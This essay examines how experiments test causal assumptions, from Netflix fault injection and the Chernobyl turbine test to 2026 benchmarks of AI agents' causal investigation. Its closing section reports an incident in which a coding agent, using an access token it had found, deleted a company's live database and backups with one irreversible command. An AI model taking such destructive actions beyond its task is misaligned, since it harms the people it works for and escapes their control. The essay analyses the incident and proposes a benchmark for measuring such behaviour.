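Engineers also break parts of live systems on purpose, a practice called fault injection. They are usually testing the causal claim that if one component fails, the others will keep the service running. Netflix began with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. A test copy of the system may not reveal the same faults, because it lacks the traffic and the accidental connections of the real one.

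Engineers limit the "blast radius", meaning the number of users a fault can affect. A later Netflix tool sent a small share of users to a copy of a service with the fault and an equal share to a normal copy. It compared how many users in each group managed to start a video and stopped the experiment if the gap became too large. If the fault reaches 1 per cent of 10 million viewers and doesn't spread, it interrupts at most 100,000 of them, even if the engineers were wrong about the system. But the fault can spread through hidden connections between components, which are often what the engineers are looking for.

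### The Chernobyl turbine test

Chernobyl's fourth reactor needed pumps to keep cooling water moving through its core. If the plant lost its power supply, designers thought the turbine could run the pumps for the short time it kept spinning. In earlier tests, the turbine's power had faded too quickly. Engineers improved the electrical equipment and tried again in the early hours of 26 April 1986.

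The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by nuclear safety advisers that is often called INSAG-7, reconstructs what happened. The planners' causal model covered how the turbine would drive the generator and how the generator would power the pumps, but left out how the pumps would affect the reactor. In this type of reactor, when more of the cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up and boil still more water. The danger was greatest at low power, with most of the control rods withdrawn.

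The test led the operators into that state:

1. They planned to begin at a thermal power of 700 megawatts, but the regional grid needed electricity and delayed the test by about nine hours.
2. When they reduced power again, it fell to 30 megawatts. They could raise it only to 200, and went ahead anyway.
3. They had withdrawn so many control rods that the remaining margin equalled about 8 rods, when the rules required at least 15. The computer that calculated this margin was 50 metres from the controls, and the operators probably did not know the figure.
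4. All eight main pumps were running, so the water entered the core close to its boiling point.
5. At 1:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine. As it slowed, four of the pumps slowed too, and more of the water boiled.
6. They pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later. The rods needed 18 seconds to enter fully, and their graphite ends first pushed water out of the lower core, which increased the reaction there. Instruments signalled a ruptured fuel channel within nine seconds.

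The advisers are not certain what started the surge, but think the rods probably contributed decisively. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this fault in 1983. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them.

The safety review missed all this because people treated the test as an electrical one. Soviet rules did not require the plant's managers to get approval from the reactor's designers. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA published alongside its own, blamed the planners' ignorance of how the reactor would behave. Nuclear News reported that, according to an official Soviet account in 1986, the planners had drafted the safety section "in a purely formal way".

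An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that the test at Chernobyl did not cause the accident, because it required no special operating conditions. The IAEA's advisers agree that other events, such as a pump failure, could have destroyed such a reactor. But the test gave the operators a reason to keep the reactor running at 200 megawatts when they could have shut it down and tried another day. The IAEA criticizes the operators most strongly for changing the plan on the spot.

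The Chernobyl accident gave 134 plant staff and emergency workers acute radiation sickness, which killed 28 of them, according to an IAEA background document. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people. WHO's *Chernobyl* attributes about 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer to the accident and projects some 2,200 radiation deaths among emergency and recovery workers over their lifetimes.

Less than six weeks later, Soviet engineers announced changes to the other reactors of this type, including extra neutron absorbers and a rule that kept the rods partly inserted. They could act so fast because specialists already understood most of the faults. The planners would have learned far more by consulting those specialists beforehand than they could have learned from the turbine test.

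### Which tests were worth running?

The table compares the cases by the features that seem most likely to explain why some tests were worthwhile.

| Test | Can the planner go back? | Part of the system exposed | Time to a useful result | Later decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More salmon spawners | Yes | One river's salmon | About four years | One a year |
| Colorado floods | Mostly | One stretch of river | Days to months | Several a decade |
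| Monetary probing | Slowly | The whole economy | Years | Several a year |
| RECOVERY | Not for patients who died | A few thousand patients | Under three months | Millions of patients |
| A/B tests | Yes, within minutes | A chosen share of users | Days to weeks | Every later visit |
| Fault injection | Usually | A small share of users | Minutes | Every later failure |
| Chernobyl | No | The whole reactor | Seconds | Few |

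A/B tests are small and easy to reverse, so they are worth running even when most ideas fail. Harm to patients in RECOVERY could not be reversed, but each patient would have faced a similar risk without the trial, and the results guided the treatment of far more people than it enrolled. Having many later decisions to inform is not enough by itself to justify a test. A central bank makes many decisions, but in Cogley and colleagues' model it would learn almost as much from ordinary shocks as from an experiment.

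Feedback was fastest at Chernobyl, but it did not help because the harm came just as quickly and the emergency shutdown made the harm worse. Limiting exposure is therefore safer than planning to react. The fault-injection tool had both a limit on exposure and a plan to react.

The tests also differed in what they measured. RECOVERY counted deaths, so it would have detected harm through any causal path, even one nobody had thought of. The engineers at Chernobyl set out to measure the turbine's electrical output, from which they could learn nothing about the reactor until it was too late.

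## How well do current AI agents test their causal assumptions?

The Chernobyl engineers chose what to test and what to measure, and AI agents increasingly make the same kinds of choices. An agent here is a language model that can take actions and observe the results. In 2026, several research groups tested whether such agents would run the right experiments by putting them into simulated systems whose causes the researchers knew.

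### Repairing a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 language models on simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output has dropped. In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day, but the best rate is 25.6. The wrong rate makes a nutrient unavailable to the plants, and the shortage damages their leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only through a confounder, each plant's planting group. Setting irrigation to 25.6 pulses a day raises the yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre a week.

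The agent knows none of this and gets a list of about 25 controls and 26 signals, with their units and usual levels. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, and it has 15 experiments in all. Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses helps little.

They grade the agent's recommended fix, a, by

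score(a) = max(0, [U(a) − U(nothing)] / [U(best fix) − U(nothing)]),

where U is the expected value of a true objective that the agent never observes. A fix works if it scores at least 0.9. Raising the greenhouse's yield to only 900 would score 0.6 and fail. To have its answer accepted, the agent must also give a mostly correct explanation. It has to name a signal that tracks the hidden cause, pick out the signals that are merely confounded with the output, and give the direction in which each real lever works.

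GPT-6 Astra met both standards in 43 per cent of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4 per cent. The first three figures are averages over three runs, and single runs vary a good deal. For example, Sol's runs on the same 54 worlds gave 43, 22 and 31 per cent.

Finding a fix was easier than explaining it. Astra's fixes worked in 53 per cent of worlds, Sol's in 44 per cent and Opus's in 38 per cent. The next table shows how often the fixes worked in each of the nine causal structures. Opus's figures come from a larger set of 540 worlds, while Astra's and Sol's are based on 18 attempts per row.

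| Causal structure | What makes it difficult | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded chain | A signal that shares a cause with the output looks like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | The records leave out some units, which distorts the correlations | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | The helpful direction looks harmful in the records | 38% | 56% | 39% |
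| Instrument only | A single setting gives access to the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported output but not the true objective | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | The best dose lies between too little and too much | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
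| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The agents did comparatively well on the surrogate trap, the one most like the cardiologists' mistake. They may not have recognised the trap, though, because a real lever can also raise the reported output.

An agent that changes one control at a time misses synergy pairs, because neither control does much alone. When there are competing causes, an agent that finds one sees the output improve and may stop there, but if each cause accounts for half the loss, fixing one scores only 0.5. The agents rarely recommended fixes for both. Three times in hidden-subtype worlds, Opus worked out the exact policy for the two groups but left out the fix for the other cause.

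### Where the investigations stopped

Because Chen and colleagues know the outcome of every possible intervention, they can check how far each investigation got. They credit an agent with testing a true lever only if it changed that lever and nothing else, so that it could attribute the effect to that lever. The table uses each model's first run.

| Model | Tested a true lever alone | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended one | Explained it too |
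| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a lever that mattered, but in about half their runs they never tried it at the right dose or in combination with the right other lever. Opus often failed earlier, because it didn't test a lever alone or tried it only in the direction the records suggested. Agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95 per cent of the time.

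A simple script did nearly as well as the best agent at repairs. It takes one batch of records, ranks the settings by their correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of one or two of them. Its fixes worked in 51 per cent of worlds, against 13 per cent for random choices. The script uses correlation only to choose which settings to test and bases its decision on interventions, so misleading records do it less harm. It also keeps all its data in memory, which the agents could not do. But its explanations of the fault were poor, and it never solved a world with competing causes or a hidden subtype.

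The agents saw only their latest result and their own notes, but could still run code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues let them see the whole conversation, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41 to 56 per cent and Qwen's from 4 to 19, while Sol's did not change. Doubling the number of experiments raised Opus's rate from 17 to 30 per cent. The limits on memory and experiments therefore lower some agents' rates, but neither limit accounts for most of the failures.

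In a second part of ACED, models answer direct questions, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models got at least 96 per cent of these right in at least one version of the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of them, yet it almost never repaired a failing system. Answering a causal question is evidently much easier for these models than working out which question to ask.

### Choosing evidence and reading it

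*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two skills more directly. In a simulated version of online A/B testing, agents buy records or experiments from a fixed budget to find which variables directly affect an outcome. The variables have random names, so an agent can't rely on what it has read about the world.

Suppose a banner brings more visitors to a page, which increases sales. Changing the banner then changes sales even if it has no direct effect on them. To test for a direct effect, an agent has to vary the banner while holding the number of visitors fixed. Liu and colleagues call this a controlled experiment. If the number of visitors can change freely, the experiment correctly measures the banner's total effect rather than its direct effect.

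Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ready-made data from controlled and uncontrolled experiments on the same systems. With the controlled data, it identified exactly the right direct causes in 14 of 15 cases. With the uncontrolled data, it did so in 9 of 15, although it could have bought more data to check. In another test, it saw the true causal graph and had to estimate only the size of each effect. It ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

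Liu and colleagues studied 3,779 runs by 13 models. Of the errors they could attribute, 94.5 per cent arose before the final inference. For example, an agent might never have tested a variable, or might have tested it with too little data or without holding the other variables fixed. The figure probably exaggerates how well agents interpret evidence, because an agent cannot misread a test that it never ran. The method also counts a variable as untested if the agent judged it from records alone. The comparison of 14 and 9 cases is better evidence, though it covers few cases and only one model.

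Giving the agents 125 times as much money raised the share of runs that found exactly the right causes from 17 to 78 per cent, but changed their method little. Only 15 per cent of runs at that budget included a controlled experiment, and none did at smaller budgets. The agents stopped leaving variables untested, but most of the remaining errors came from tests that didn't hold the other variables fixed.

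Adding four basic statistical tools without raising the budget improved accuracy more than raising the budget 125-fold did. Because the benchmark has no hidden confounders, cheap records can also be enough to separate direct from indirect effects.

Two changes made agents run controlled experiments more often. When Liu and colleagues limited how much data an agent could buy at once, the share of runs with a controlled experiment rose from 22 to 73 per cent, and the share with the right answer rose from 21 to 64 per cent. A written five-step procedure had a similar effect on three models that had never run a controlled experiment, and they reached 87, 73 and 40 per cent accuracy. GPT-6 Astra reached 100 per cent without the procedure, but two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted reached only 60 and 53 per cent, so running them is not enough to ensure the right answer. By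 comparison, a standard statistical routine found the right causes in 299 of 300 trials at the usual budget.

In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a conventional algorithm also outscored language models. Each had to draw the whole causal graph of four to seven variables from 15 to 50 records and a few interventions. The score combines the share of submitted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. The algorithm scored 42.7 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9, about the same as random graphs (23.6). The algorithm drew few arrows and got two-thirds of them right, while the language models guessed more freely. Sonnet scored 36.1 per cent without any interventions. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign here that Sonnet could use the results of its own experiments.

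### Small puzzles

Agents do much better when there are few possible explanations and they know what kinds to expect. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models and adults on a version of the blicket machine, which lights up for certain objects. With four objects and two kinds of rule, there were 32 possibilities. When any one of the right objects was enough to light the machine, GPT-5 identified the objects and the rule in all 24 attempts, and 48 of 51 adults did so. When the machine needed all the right objects together, GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 attempts, and 34 of 51 adults did. The other five models succeeded in between 1 and 15 of 24 attempts on this harder rule.

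Under the harder rule, GPT-5's successful runs took 10.4 tests on average, and successful adults took 11.2. Samiei and colleagues stress that the top six adults needed only 8.5, but they picked those six for their performance, which makes the comparison demanding.

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) found in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always solved puzzles like these, which have fixed rules. The researchers therefore changed the rule without warning after the machine had lit up three times. In 12 of 110 runs, the agent gave its answer just after the change, before it had seen the old rule fail. It kept testing in 81 runs and was right in 79 of them. When the new rule required three objects together, the agent's accuracy in the runs where it kept testing fell to about 80 per cent.

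So the agent could usually recover from a surprise, but it sometimes stopped before one occurred. Nothing in its instructions suggested that the rule might change, so it may have had no more reason to test for a change than the planner had to test for the common cause it overlooked.

### Games without instructions

Results from ARC-AGI-3 look very different. It is a set of 135 turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does and what the goal is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved every game, while every frontier model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The score for each completed level is

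(human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human on a level scores 1 per cent for it, so a very low score can mean that the agent was slow.

Scores rose quickly over the next nine months. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses older material.

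| Date of report | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached its scores in November. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts adapted setups if they use general settings that are open to everyone and contain no knowledge of the benchmark. A strategy that people write for one game does not meet these conditions. With one such strategy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on the game the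 strategy was written for and zero on an unfamiliar one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning with them. One would expect this from Richens and Everitt's theorem that agents which cope with enough changes must have learned a causal model.

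The age of the models explains some of the other poor results, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.26 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but it cannot explain why Astra failed in more than half of ACED's worlds. Limited memory explains part of that failure, because Astra improved on both benchmarks when it could see more of its own past. But even with its full history, it failed in 44 per cent of ACED's worlds, compared with almost none of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

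The rest of the gap probably comes from the kind of evidence available. Everything a player sees in a game follows from the rules and its own moves, whereas ACED supplies records distorted by confounding or selection. A player can also tell when it has finished a level, but an ACED agent never sees the true objective. It has to decide whether a partial improvement is good enough, and it does worse if it stops early in worlds with two causes. Finally, a game requires only successful play, while ACED agents must also explain their fixes. They correctly explained only 55 per cent of the working fixes they found.

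Most practical problems resemble ACED in these respects. A company's records are confounded, and no message appears when someone has found the last cause of a fault. But ACED may understate what agents can do, because its random causal roles make the models' knowledge of real systems almost useless.

### Experiments that do harm

None of these tests measures whether an agent weighs the harm its experiments could do. In ACED, each experiment uses one of 15 tries whatever happens to the 400 units, and a recommendation that makes the system worse scores zero, the same as doing nothing. In Liu and colleagues' test, the penalty depends on the amount of data, so setting a variable to a dangerous value is penalised no more than setting it to a safe one. ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra actions but not damage.

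Counting the harm done by experiments would change which investigations look good. Suppose an agent in the greenhouse ran 15 one-week experiments, and each lowered the yield of its batch by 100 grams per square metre. The fix gains 350 grams a week, so applying it to a single batch would take a little over four weeks to make up the 1,500 grams lost. If one of the experiments killed the plants, that batch would never recover, but the agent would get the same ACED score.

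Some of ACED's direct questions are about harm, in which the agent has to improve one outcome without worsening a protected one. These were the hardest decisions in the set. Averaged over the 17 models, accuracy was between 45 and 55 per cent, depending on the tools and how the agent organised its work. The grade still covers only the final choice, not what the agent did to reach it.

The tests also include instructions to investigate, but in ordinary work an agent must notice for itself that it is relying on an assumption it should check. An agent failed to do this in April 2026 at PocketOS, a software company that serves car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups with one command to Railway, which hosted them.

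According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent found a mismatch in the login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which the company had not realised allowed such deletions. The Verge advises some caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation. Railway later helped PocketOS recover the data.

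The agent presumably believed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It could probably have checked what the volume contained quickly and without harm. Instead, it tested its belief on the live system with an action it could not undo. The company's staff had also not tested their belief about what the token could do.

One incident cannot show how often agents behave like this. A benchmark could measure the frequency by giving agents an ordinary task with a few irreversible actions among the controls, and recording whether they check what those actions would affect before using them.
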